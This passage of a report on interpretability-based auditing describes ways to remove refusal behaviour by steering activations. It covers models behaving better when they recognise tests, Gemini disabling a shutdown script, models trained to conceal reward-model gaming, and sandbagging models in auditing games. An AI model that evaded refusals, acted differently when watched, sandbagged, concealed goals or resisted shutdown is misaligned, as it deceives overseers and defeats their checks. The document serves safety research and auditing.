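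Some searches take less compute and don't need the model's activations. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2025) uses the probability the model assigns to each input token to predict errors on idioms and figurative language. This method did better than standard baselines on five datasets. It flags particular inputs but, unlike the analysis of repeated words, doesn't locate the fault or suggest which other inputs would trigger it.

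## Testing safety training by changing a model's internal states

Searching for an input that makes a model fail can take a long time, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. A red teamer with white-box access can instead change the model's internal state directly. They pick a feature that seems to support a safe behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, weaken that feature while the model answers, and check whether the model still behaves safely.

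If the behaviour disappears, safety training depends heavily on that feature, and anything else that weakens the feature could also remove the behaviour. If the behaviour survives, the model may have several mechanisms that can compensate for one another, or the tester may have picked the wrong feature. As in other steering experiments, the tester should compare the result with equally strong steering in a random direction and check that the answers are still coherent.

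### A direction for refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction in its internal states that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Removing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, with little effect on their other abilities. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked how yoga benefits physical health, one model replied that the information could be dangerous.

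Someone who has a model's weights can make this change permanent, so a developer who publishes the weights can't rely on refusal training alone to prevent misuse.

Other results in the same paper suggest that refusal doesn't depend on this direction alone. Llama-2 has a standard system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes safety rules. With the direction removed, the 70-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers to 63 percent of test requests without this prompt but only 4 percent with it, so something else in the model apparently supported refusal when the prompt was included. The system prompt made little difference in the Qwen models, and Arditi and colleagues think its wording doesn't fully explain the contrast.

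A tester who removes directions one at a time can wrongly conclude that only one of them causes a refusal when two contribute. Suppose a model refuses when its measurements along two directions add up to more than 3, and a harmful request measures 4 along the first and 2 along the second. Removing the first direction leaves 2, so the model complies. Removing the second leaves 4, so it still refuses.

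Later studies found more than one direction that controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested, and each direction in these cones controls refusal. A two-dimensional cone, for example, contains every direction you can make by adding positive amounts of two basic directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted refusals into 11 categories, such as safety refusals and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and found a distinct direction for each. Steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much, but removing directions left other refusal components in place. The study attributes this to a core of features that all refusals share, plus others that affect how the model phrases a particular kind of refusal.

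Recognising harm also seems to be separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues that found a different direction in the model's internal states for each. A jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while complying with it, so a monitor that reads the harmfulness direction might catch some jailbreaks that suppress refusal.

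### Eight open models under two methods

Agarwal, Kaur and colleagues (2026) used steering to audit eight open models in *Breaking Bad*, which they presented at a 2025 workshop. They compared two published methods, Universal Steering and Representation Engineering. Both derive a direction for jailbroken behaviour from contrasting examples and shift the model's internal states along it, but they calculate the direction differently, and Universal Steering alters more of the network. Another language model, Grok-4, judged the answers to 100 harmful requests.

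| Model | Unsafe answers, Universal Steering | Unsafe answers, Representation Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 57% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (compressed to 4 bits) | 91% | 83% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57% | 82% |
| Phi4-3.8B | 1% | 67% |
| Phi4-14B | 55% | 0% |

GPT-oss-120B refused under weak pushes and wrote gibberish under strong ones, and the search found no setting in between at which it mostly complied. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the model is robust to changes in its internal state, because a third method might still break it. Phi4-14B would have looked equally robust if tested only with Representation Engineering, and Phi4-3.8B nearly so if tested only with Universal Steering. The result also doesn't extend to the 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-oss, which had the highest failure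 rate of all the models under one of the methods.

The high figures show how easily refusal breaks, rather than how much harm the altered model could do, because the judge counted an answer as unsafe if the model went along with the request, whether or not the answer was useful. One answer counted as unsafe, about counterfeiting money, amounted to advice to use a fake bill. Agarwal and colleagues also report no comparison with random directions, so some of the failures might come from disturbing the model in general.

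### What changes inside a model during a jailbreak

An outside user can't steer a model's activations and has to rely on the prompt. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) studied what jailbreak prompts do inside a model in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*. They built attribution graphs on Llama-2-7B for 30 pairs of prompts, each with one harmless prompt and one attack. Only four of the attacks succeeded.

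They measured how much the graphs in each pair differed overall, how many features the attack suppressed, how many new ones appeared, and how much the strongest paths changed. Only the last measure, which they call path rerouting, had a statistically significant correlation with success (*r* = 0.46). It is the change in strength of each of the harmless graph's strongest paths under attack, relative to the path's original strength. A path that falls from 0.20 to 0.05, for example, scores 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75.

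A correlation of 0.46 means that the measure accounts for about a fifth of the variation in success (0.46² ≈ 0.21). By the paper's test, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about once in 100 tries. With four measures, the chance of at least one such correlation is about 4 percent, which is still fairly low. The bigger problem is that the correlation depends on only four successes. Two of the four successful replies open with what sounds like a caution, although Wagle and colleagues say that at least one goes on to technical content. Reclassifying a single reply could change the correlation noticeably.

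The researchers then removed the three features that had risen most in each successful attack. All four attacks still worked. But the abstract says that targeted interventions "improve model robustness" and refers to experiments on several open models, though the paper's experiments use only one. The introduction correctly says that the interventions failed.

Jailbreaks may still have a small set of causes despite these failures. The three features made up only about 15 percent of the new activity, and the researchers chose them by how much their activity had risen. In the studies of emergent misalignment, the size of that rise was a poor guide to which features had an effect.

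An appendix repeats the analysis on 500 more pairs, 42 of them with successful attacks, but it can't confirm the small study's result because path rerouting was exactly zero for every pair. The harmless prompts and the attacks were on unrelated topics, so their graphs had no paths in common, and the calculation returns zero when there are no shared paths to compare. The measure therefore gives identical graphs the same score as graphs with nothing in common. Wagle and colleagues acknowledge that it works only when the attack starts from the harmless prompt's topic. Among 11 attacks of that kind in the original set, a cutoff on path rerouting perfectly separated the four successes from the seven failures. But they chose the cutoff after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new attacks.

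### Why recognising a test can hide a weakness

Safety tests assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Evaluation awareness undermines this. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves at a rate *m* whenever it takes the situation to be real. Then

measured rate = (1 − *a*) × *m*

If the model recognises 90 percent of the tests and *m* is 10 percent, the tests will show a rate of 1 percent. In real use, where there is no test to recognise, the rate would be 10 percent.

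This became a practical problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness partly caused the model's low rates of deception. The problem remains, since Anthropic found that statements that the model is being tested appear significantly more often in Claude Sonnet 5's outputs than in those of earlier models.

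### Suppressing the recognition

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a test using 100 invented "honeypot" scenarios, in which the model gets an opportunity to do something wrong for its own benefit, such as deleting incriminating files. In more than 80 percent of them, Sonnet 4.5 said that it was being tested, and it misbehaved in none.

They then suppressed 14 directions that might represent evaluation awareness, one at a time. Four were features that had become more active on misalignment tests during training, including one for fake or suspicious content. They found the others by inspecting more features and by comparing pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one describing a fictional scenario and one a real scenario.

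Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. Misbehaviour rose to at most 8 or 9 percent, and was between 0 and 5 percent for most directions. Suppressing ten random features with equal force produced no misbehaviour, so the rise wasn't just due to disturbing the model. That control matches the ten features on the list but not the four directions from contrasting prompts, which had different strengths.

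The size of the effect depended on the test:

| Test | Claude Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 with awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | About 11% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | Over 40% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | Not given | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, the most effective direction undid most of the apparent improvement over Sonnet 4. On the research sabotage test it undid very little, although the model had said every time that it was being tested. Evaluation awareness may therefore explain much of the progress on the honeypots but hardly any on research sabotage. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, but had also improved for other reasons.

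Anthropic points out that the model may have behaved well because recognising a test reminded it of its ethical principles, rather than to deceive its testers. The suppression may also have slightly damaged its reasoning. In one honeypot, the altered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual for a model that misbehaves without steering. Damaged reasoning fits less well with an example from a separate set of longer tests, where the altered model used private user data marked "do not use" for training and wrote that it was violating the policy as it did so.

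Suppressing evaluation awareness may have no effect on other models. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suppressed it in two models, and neither became more biased towards its own survival. In the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned evaluation in 42.6 percent of its answers and had a low bias score. This sort of result most needs a steering test, but the researchers couldn't run one because they had no access to the model's activations.

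### Recognition the model doesn't mention

Counting how often a model's output mentions being tested can miss cases where the model recognises a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this unstated recognition in Claude Opus 4.6 using NLAs, which turn activations into text descriptions. They sampled 50 random tokens from the model's response in each transcript, and a grader read the descriptions for those tokens. They counted the model as aware in a transcript if at least one description referred to an evaluation.

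By this measure, awareness exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested. For comparison, the measure flagged two of 50 transcripts from real coding work, or 4 percent, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

The 5 percent threshold is only just above this background rate, which is itself uncertain. If the true rate were 10 percent, a sample of 50 would still contain two or fewer flagged transcripts about one time in nine. Counting a transcript on the strength of one description in 50 also makes small errors add up. If the NLA or the grader went wrong on one description in 1,000, the share of transcripts wrongly flagged would be

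1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049

or nearly 5 percent. Results just above the threshold therefore mean little by themselves.

The researchers also checked that the measure changes when it should. Steering Opus 4.6 towards or away from evaluation awareness raised or lowered the measure, respectively, on all six evaluations they tried. This is weaker support than it sounds, because an NLA might just be describing the direction that the researchers had added. Rewriting the prompts to look more like real requests is a better check because it doesn't edit the activations directly. The measure then fell or stayed the same on 11 evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

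The measure can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. In a test that gives the model a reason to commit blackmail, Opus 4.6 stated its suspicions more often than the NLA detected them, probably because the 50 tokens rarely included the relevant sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the figures only to compare evaluations. A score of 20 percent doesn't mean the model assigns a 20 percent probability to being tested.

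Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better, either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes transcripts, mostly from an early version of the model, that the company's monitoring had flagged as concerning. In some, the model behaved well and didn't mention being tested, but the NLA's descriptions indicated that it thought it was. In others, the model complied even though the descriptions indicated that it thought the test was about whether it would refuse.

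A model's refusal rate seems to depend on the perceived purpose of the test. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, gave Qwen3-32B 55 harmful prompts that were especially likely to make it mention testing. It refused 35 percent of the time when it didn't mention a test, 43 percent when it interpreted the prompt as a test of its abilities, and 80 percent when it interpreted the prompt as a test of its safety.

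"Halving evaluation awareness" can therefore describe changes with quite different effects on refusal. Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers mention a test of ability, 20 percent mention a test of safety, and the refusal rates are those above. The overall refusal rate is then about 46 percent. If steering removes all the mentions of ability tests, and those answers then have the same refusal rate as answers that mention no test, the overall rate falls only to 44 percent. If it removes the mentions of safety tests instead, the overall rate falls to about 37 percent.

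These figures are correlations. To test for a causal effect, Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted sentences of each kind into the model's reasoning, but their paper is inconsistent about the result. Sentences about safety tests made the model comply more according to the results section, but refuse more according to the discussion.

### Whether a real input could cause the same failure

One objection to all of these steering tests is that they may put the model in a state that no real input would produce. If so, the intervention caused the failure, and fixing the failure would not protect anyone.

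Strong steering can move activations far outside their normal range, and the label on a direction may be misleading. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that features for sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as features for scheming did. Zhuang and Aranguri cite another study in which unrelated directions suppressed evaluation awareness as well as directions chosen for that purpose, though random features did not work as well in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment.

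The model might even detect the intervention. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report when someone was steering them, and the best detected 95.5 percent of cases with no false alarms. A model without this training may detect much less. Detecting the steering didn't help the trained models resist it, and they were easier to steer than before the training.

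For some failures, however, there is evidence that ordinary inputs can produce a similar state. Adversarial suffixes are strings of text that jailbreak a model when added to a request. In a preliminary analysis, Arditi and colleagues found that these suffixes suppress the same refusal direction that the researchers had removed by hand. Similarly, jailbreaks that ask a model to play a character without rules activate the toxic persona feature that OpenAI's researchers used to cause misalignment.

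Anthropic looked for the same kind of evidence on Sonnet 4.5's honeypots. The researchers took 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of the model and checked whether four of the evaluation-awareness features predicted which were misaligned. Among responses that didn't mention testing, the features predicted misalignment slightly better than chance, even when the researchers measured them on the prompt alone. The features therefore seem to play some part in the model's normal behaviour, though they explain only a small fraction of the variation.

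Prompts can also change evaluation awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that outputs a marker as a sign of its awareness. When told that the scenario was not an evaluation, the model almost never output the marker on any dataset, and such prompts worked better than steering. A developer can therefore check a steering result by making the test more realistic and seeing whether the model misbehaves in the same way.

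Researchers can also record how strongly a feature is active across many real conversations and keep the intervention within that range. If the projection normally lies between −1 and 6, a failure that appears at 0 is more worrying than one that appears only at −20. Staying within the range rules out the most artificial cases, but it doesn't guarantee a realistic state, because the resulting combination of features may never occur in practice.

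The objection is much weaker for models with public weights, because an attacker can change their internal states directly, without finding an input that does so. For a closed model, a steering failure is best treated as a reason to look for a prompt that causes the same failure.

### Training against altered states

Developers can also use these failures in training. Ordinary adversarial training finds inputs that make a model fail and trains it to handle them, but it tends to protect poorly against attacks unlike those used in training. *Latent adversarial training* instead changes the model's activations to cause failures, so developers don't need to find inputs that trigger them. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) argues that activations represent abstract concepts, so changing them may expose failures that no training example would.

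Each round of training has two steps. An algorithm first looks for the small change δ to an activation *h* that makes the model's behaviour worst, which means the change that gives the highest loss *L*. The developer then updates the model's weights to reduce the loss under that change. Over many rounds, the training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

max *L*(*h* + δ), over all δ no larger than a set limit ε

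Suppose a model refuses when its measurement along a refusal direction is above 3, and a harmful request gives 4.4. If the algorithm can shift the measurement by at most 2, it can lower it to 2.4, and the model complies. Training then changes the weights so that the model refuses even after this push. Training could strengthen the model's response to harmful requests, so that the measurement starts at 5.4 and the push lowers it only to 3.4. It could also lower the threshold to 2, but then the model would refuse a harmless request that measures 2.6. Developers therefore have to check for unnecessary refusals as well as robustness.

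In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used the method to remove trojans (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off) without examples of the trigger. The method also helped against kinds of attack that they had left out of training.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) developed a targeted version of the algorithm that pushes the model towards a specific harmful behaviour, whereas the original pushes it away from good answers in any direction that works. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning mostly suppresses unwanted abilities without removing them, so a jailbreak can bring them back. Their version removed backdoors more effectively than earlier methods, again without knowledge of the trigger.

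Internal states that no input can produce are less of a problem in training than in an audit. A failure found in such a state is a false alarm for an auditor, but training against it mainly wastes some computation and may make the model slightly too cautious. The greater risk is that the model learns to resist only the kinds of change used in training. Phi4-14B fully resisted one steering method but gave unsafe answers more than half the time under another, so developers should test the finished model with methods that weren't used in training.

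## Comparing internal methods with cheaper ones

Most of the methods so far need white-box access, and some also need a lot of computing power. An investigator can often try a less demanding method first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, searching the training data or asking the model to explain itself.

Internal methods also differ widely in how much compute they need. A probe reuses activations that the model has already computed, so running it takes almost no extra compute. NLAs need much more. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed 36 hours on 16 high-end processors, or 576 processor-hours, for the reinforcement learning stage alone. At about 500 tokens per description, an NLA would write 500,000 tokens to describe every token of a 1,000-token answer, while another language model could read the answer itself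 by processing 1,000 tokens.

### Explaining a failure without looking inside

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a case that needed no internal methods. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems to solve in a computer terminal, and warned it that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished them all. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script to prevent this, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

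The researchers began by reading Gemini's written reasoning, because white-box methods took a lot of resources to apply to a model of this size. The reasoning suggested that what looked like self-preservation was confusion, because Gemini couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. They tested this explanation by stating in the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else. Gemini then allowed the shutdown every time, and they investigated no further.

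Conflicting instructions are a convincing explanation because they account for both the resistance and its disappearance when the prompt was made clearer. A model with a strong drive to avoid shutdown would probably still have resisted at least some of the time. Other explanations remain possible, for instance that the clearer prompt looked more like a test.

A model's written reasoning is an easy source of explanations, but it misled Anthropic at first about the Mythos 5 attacks, so each explanation still needs testing. Rerunning the model with an edited prompt or transcript is often enough to test one.

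The same approach works for a single sentence of the reasoning. In a companion post, Google DeepMind describes restarting a model many times from just before and just after a sentence. If 40 of 100 continuations from before the sentence reach the right answer, and 75 of 100 from after it do, the sentence raised the chance of a right answer by about 35 percentage points. This takes 200 partial reruns and no access to activations, but the investigator must be able to make the model continue from a partly written answer.

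An investigator who suspects evaluation awareness could, with even less effort, ask the model whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out two problems with this. The model can look back over the whole conversation when it answers, so it may realize that it was being tested only when asked. The model may also lie, which is especially a problem with the models that investigators worry about most.

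### Games with a planted flaw

To compare methods fairly, researchers need models whose flaws they already know. In an *auditing game*, the organisers train a model to have a particular flaw, and investigators try to find it without being told what it is.

In the best-known game, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran in 2025, the hidden flaw was the model's goal of getting high scores from a *reward model*, a program that grades a language model's answers during training. The organisers first trained the model on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 mistaken preferences that all reward models supposedly share. They then trained it to act on 47 of these and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes and avoided telling people to see a doctor.

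Investigators could notice such habits just by talking to the model, but to win they had to discover the motive behind them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of the four human teams succeeded.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success at this task depended crucially on access to the training data. Interpretability tools could help an investigator succeed, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that they did so by helping to trace the odd behaviour to the data that caused it. Four teams are also too few to rank methods, and a team can't repeat the task once it knows the answer.

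### Automated auditors

Language models can play the same game many times because each run starts with no memory of the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an agent that could talk to the target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent won 13 percent of the time and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. The win rate rose to 42 percent when many agents worked in parallel and an outer system combined their findings.

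Much of that improvement could come simply from trying more often. If each attempt has a 13 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in four is

1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.43

The combined system therefore did about as well as someone who made four attempts and could tell which was right. Identifying the right answer is not trivial in a real audit, because there is no answer key.

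Anthropic concluded that interpretability tools and semantic search, which searches the training data by meaning, were key to winning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents in this experiment could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, including the documents about the fictional study, but failed with an SAE whose training data left those documents out. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as an elaborate way of searching the training data, which an investigator who has the data can do directly for much less money.

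Another of Anthropic's agents worked only by holding hundreds of conversations with each target. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, although a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

An audit is easier when the model doesn't hide its flaw. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's usual audit on three models trained to sabotage the company openly and two harmless ones. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. Five models are a small sample, but the result suggests that existing methods can detect overt sabotage.

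### Finding the motive without the training data

An investigator won't always have the training data, and a flaw may not come from any particular part of it. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an NLA could reveal the motive in the reward-model game directly. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that did not include the fictional study, then gave an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 different combinations of tools.

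Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data won 12 to 15 percent of the time with the NLA and less than 3 percent of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the response and found descriptions of the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The SAE revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, and adding it to any combination of tools did not reliably raise the win rate.

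At these rates, an investigator would need seven or eight attempts on average to get one success with the NLA, and more than 33 without it. The NLA has a clear advantage, but most of the reports would still be wrong, and NLAs are known to invent details.

Direct search did well when the agents could search only the *pretraining corpus*, the text from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents. These agents often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately. The NLA did not help them, and the researchers say it was almost a distraction. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they expected the fault to come from the later stages and mostly searched there. The NLA did help this second group.

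The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of individual quirks that agents found. Ordinary conversation was enough to find the quirks, but the NLA helped agents connect a quirk they had already noticed with the motive behind it.

The choice of layer may have favoured the NLA. It read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias. When the researchers trained NLAs on a later layer, the descriptions mentioned specific biases but not the idea of reward models. In a real audit, the investigator wouldn't know beforehand which layer to read, so they might have to train several NLAs.

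The researchers also changed the grading rules. They thought the earlier rules gave too little credit to reports that established the motive from the model's internals rather than its training data, so they added a clause to credit such evidence. This is reasonable, since a correct answer from an NLA might not count otherwise. But it means the win rates are not directly comparable with the earlier 13 and 42 percent, which also came from a different auditor model.

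### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

All of these win rates come from one target model. To find out which tools work more generally, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for their AuditBench benchmark. The models cover 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

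Each behaviour had four versions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Each model was then trained not to confess to the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger form of training.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 attempts per set. The agent could always chat with the target, and the researchers added one more tool at a time. It ended each attempt with ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right.

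| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the target continue plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's side of a conversation, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the target's reply for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from an automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
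| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, and in each, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts and returned all the target's answers to the agent. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent used them poorly. In two-thirds of the attempts where it could have had the target continue plain text, it never did.

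White-box tools helped with only some models. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, but the best black-box tool reached 86.6 percent. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the weaker training, the success rate was about 34 percent with or without white-box tools. On models with the stronger training, adding white-box tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

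For one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, an agent using ordinary chat succeeded in only one of 16 attempts on a model trained on documents. With an SAE, it succeeded in eight, because features related to regulation led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle and in 15 with the best black-box tool. The internal tools gave a useful clue, but the black-box tool also provided it.

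No white-box tool helped the agent find the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. When the target wrote the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to the answer in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the SAE and the oracle, though, because they read activations from 50 general prompts. If the relevant features are active only when the user works at Anthropic, those prompts probably didn't activate them.

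Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an agent can receive good evidence and still miss the answer. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE showed features for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering often made targets admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time following these up. A more capable auditor than Haiku 4.5 might avoid some of these mistakes.

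AuditBench therefore supports trying varied prompts first, but its ranking of tools might not hold for real flaws. A model trained on documents about its own flaw may reproduce similar text when asked to continue plain text, but a model with an accidental flaw may never have seen such documents. On the hardest targets, which learned their flaws from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing them, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

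White-box methods have done better when investigators also had the model from before the flaw appeared. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study by Minder and colleagues in which an agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than methods that relied on prompting.

### Models that underperform on purpose

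The AuditBench behaviours show up in a model's answers if someone asks about the right subject. *Sandbagging*, when a model hides what it can do, is harder to see because the answers look like honest mistakes. A model that did this on a test of dangerous abilities could seem safe enough to release.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning they scored lower on some tests than they could have, and the other three were honest. The red team also gave some of the five models harmless odd habits, such as switching languages, to confuse the blue team, who had to identify the sandbagging models.

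In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and relied mostly on reading transcripts and varying prompts. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It was more than 90 percent confident that each honest model was sandbagging, and it was willing to deploy only one model, which was a sandbagger. That model's mistakes closely resembled those of a weaker model, so reading its answers revealed little.

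The blue team also had probes for deception, which correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers on many tests. Relying on them more would have somewhat improved the team's predictions, though some of the harmless habits also triggered them. The team didn't rely on the probes much because it had no good way to check their results or interpret their scores.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. The most useful method in the study was training on a single correct answer to a test question. It restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, including in analysis after the game, but it sometimes improved the honest models too. A higher score after training therefore shows that a model can do better, but doesn't show that it had been sandbagging.

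The blue team still classified only two of the five models correctly. It caught the sandbagger it had missed and cleared one honest model, but lost confidence in its correct verdict on the other sandbagger. It ran out of time to try the training on the hacking test where that model underperformed, though later analysis suggests the training would have exposed the model.

White-box methods thus did better than black-box ones in this game, but worse than the best black-box ones in AuditBench. The game's rules explain some of the difference. The red team could train its models to fool black-box monitors but not white-box detectors. It also trained the models directly to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about it in writing, where the blue team could have caught them.

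The best method probably also depends on the kind of flaw. If a flaw is visible in the answers to certain questions, the main difficulty is finding those questions, and a helper model can produce many of them cheaply. If the answers look the same whether or not the model is hiding something, more questions of the same kind add little. An investigator then needs evidence from the activations, or an intervention, such as training, that makes the model behave differently in the two cases.

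Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs and several other methods after the game. Some looked promising, but by then the investigators knew which models were sandbagging. The study had one blue team and only ten models, five of them from a practice round, which is too few to estimate any method's detection rate reliably.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. For months it measured progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations with a given number of features. The team later concluded that it had learned little from these measurements about whether SAEs were useful, because nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be for any practical purpose.

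Practical tasks were more informative, and the results were mostly disappointing. A classifier based on a few SAE features generally did not handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, although the team had expected it to because people could interpret the features. SAEs also did poorly at *unlearning*, the removal of particular knowledge from a model. As a result, the team made SAE research a lower priority.

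The researchers still consider SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as the features that represent whether a model knows about a person. But once an investigator knows what to study, the researchers recommend collecting examples of it and using a simpler method. The reward-model game only partly fits this advice, because finding an unsuspected motive is the kind of discovery SAEs should be good at, yet an SAE trained on general text did not reliably help.

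In late 2025, the team announced a broader change of direction, from seeking a complete account of how a network works to what it calls *pragmatic interpretability*. It now chooses a safety problem, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. It recommends starting with prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning.

Two of those four use internals, so a method that takes less work isn't always a black-box one. The team's main example is suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where SAEs did not beat simple steering. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses the same example to argue for measuring research against practical tasks.

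A reader commenting on the team's post objects that this approach undervalues basic research. The reader argues that nobody could have predicted the uses of the most important scientific breakthroughs, and asks how Newton or Darwin would have fared if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. This is a good objection to ending research on an immature method, but it has less force when a developer is choosing a tool for a model it plans to release next month.

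### If written reasoning becomes less informative

Simpler methods worked on the shutdown case because Gemini's written reasoning described the conflict between its instructions. They may work less well on future models. Google DeepMind warns that a change in training could accidentally make written reasoning less informative, and newer models can already solve harder problems without writing out their steps.

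Models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words would be a larger change. Researchers have built early versions, and Google DeepMind expects the field to move to such models eventually, because a list of numbers can carry much more information than a token. Investigators would then have no written reasoning to read and would need a way to translate the numbers into language. NLAs attempt a similar translation for activations. It is hard to prepare for this change because nobody knows how closely today's experimental models resemble the ones that might replace current systems.

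Internal methods may not work where cheaper ones fail. Barez and colleagues write that it is unclear whether current methods can handle the important failures that behavioural tests handle badly. Rewording a prompt can also change its attribution graph. The stronger argument for internal methods is that they tend to fail for different reasons than transcript reading does, so agreement between the two is better evidence than either alone.

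Monitoring a model in use is a separate case, because there the internal method may be the cheapest one. Google DeepMind suggests using probes as a first check and saving expensive investigations for whatever they flag. Suppose a model gives a million answers, 100 of which are harmful, and a probe flags 90 percent of the harmful answers and 1 percent of the others:

harmful answers flagged: 100 × 0.9 = 90

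harmless answers flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

A language model then has to read only the 10,000 or so answers the probe flags, instead of a million. The probe misses ten harmful answers, which get no second check. Fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged answers is harmful, so the probe can't replace the language model's closer reading.

### Choosing a method

None of these studies compared every method on every task, so the table below is a judgement based on their results.

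| Task | Cheapest adequate method | Sign that internals are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Explain one strange action | Read the written reasoning, then change the prompt to test the explanation | The behaviour continues after a change that should have stopped it |
| Find the source of a flaw in training | Search the training data | The data are unavailable, or nobody knows what to search for |
| Look for unknown flaws | Have a helper model write many varied prompts | Odd habits turn up but nothing in the answers connects them |
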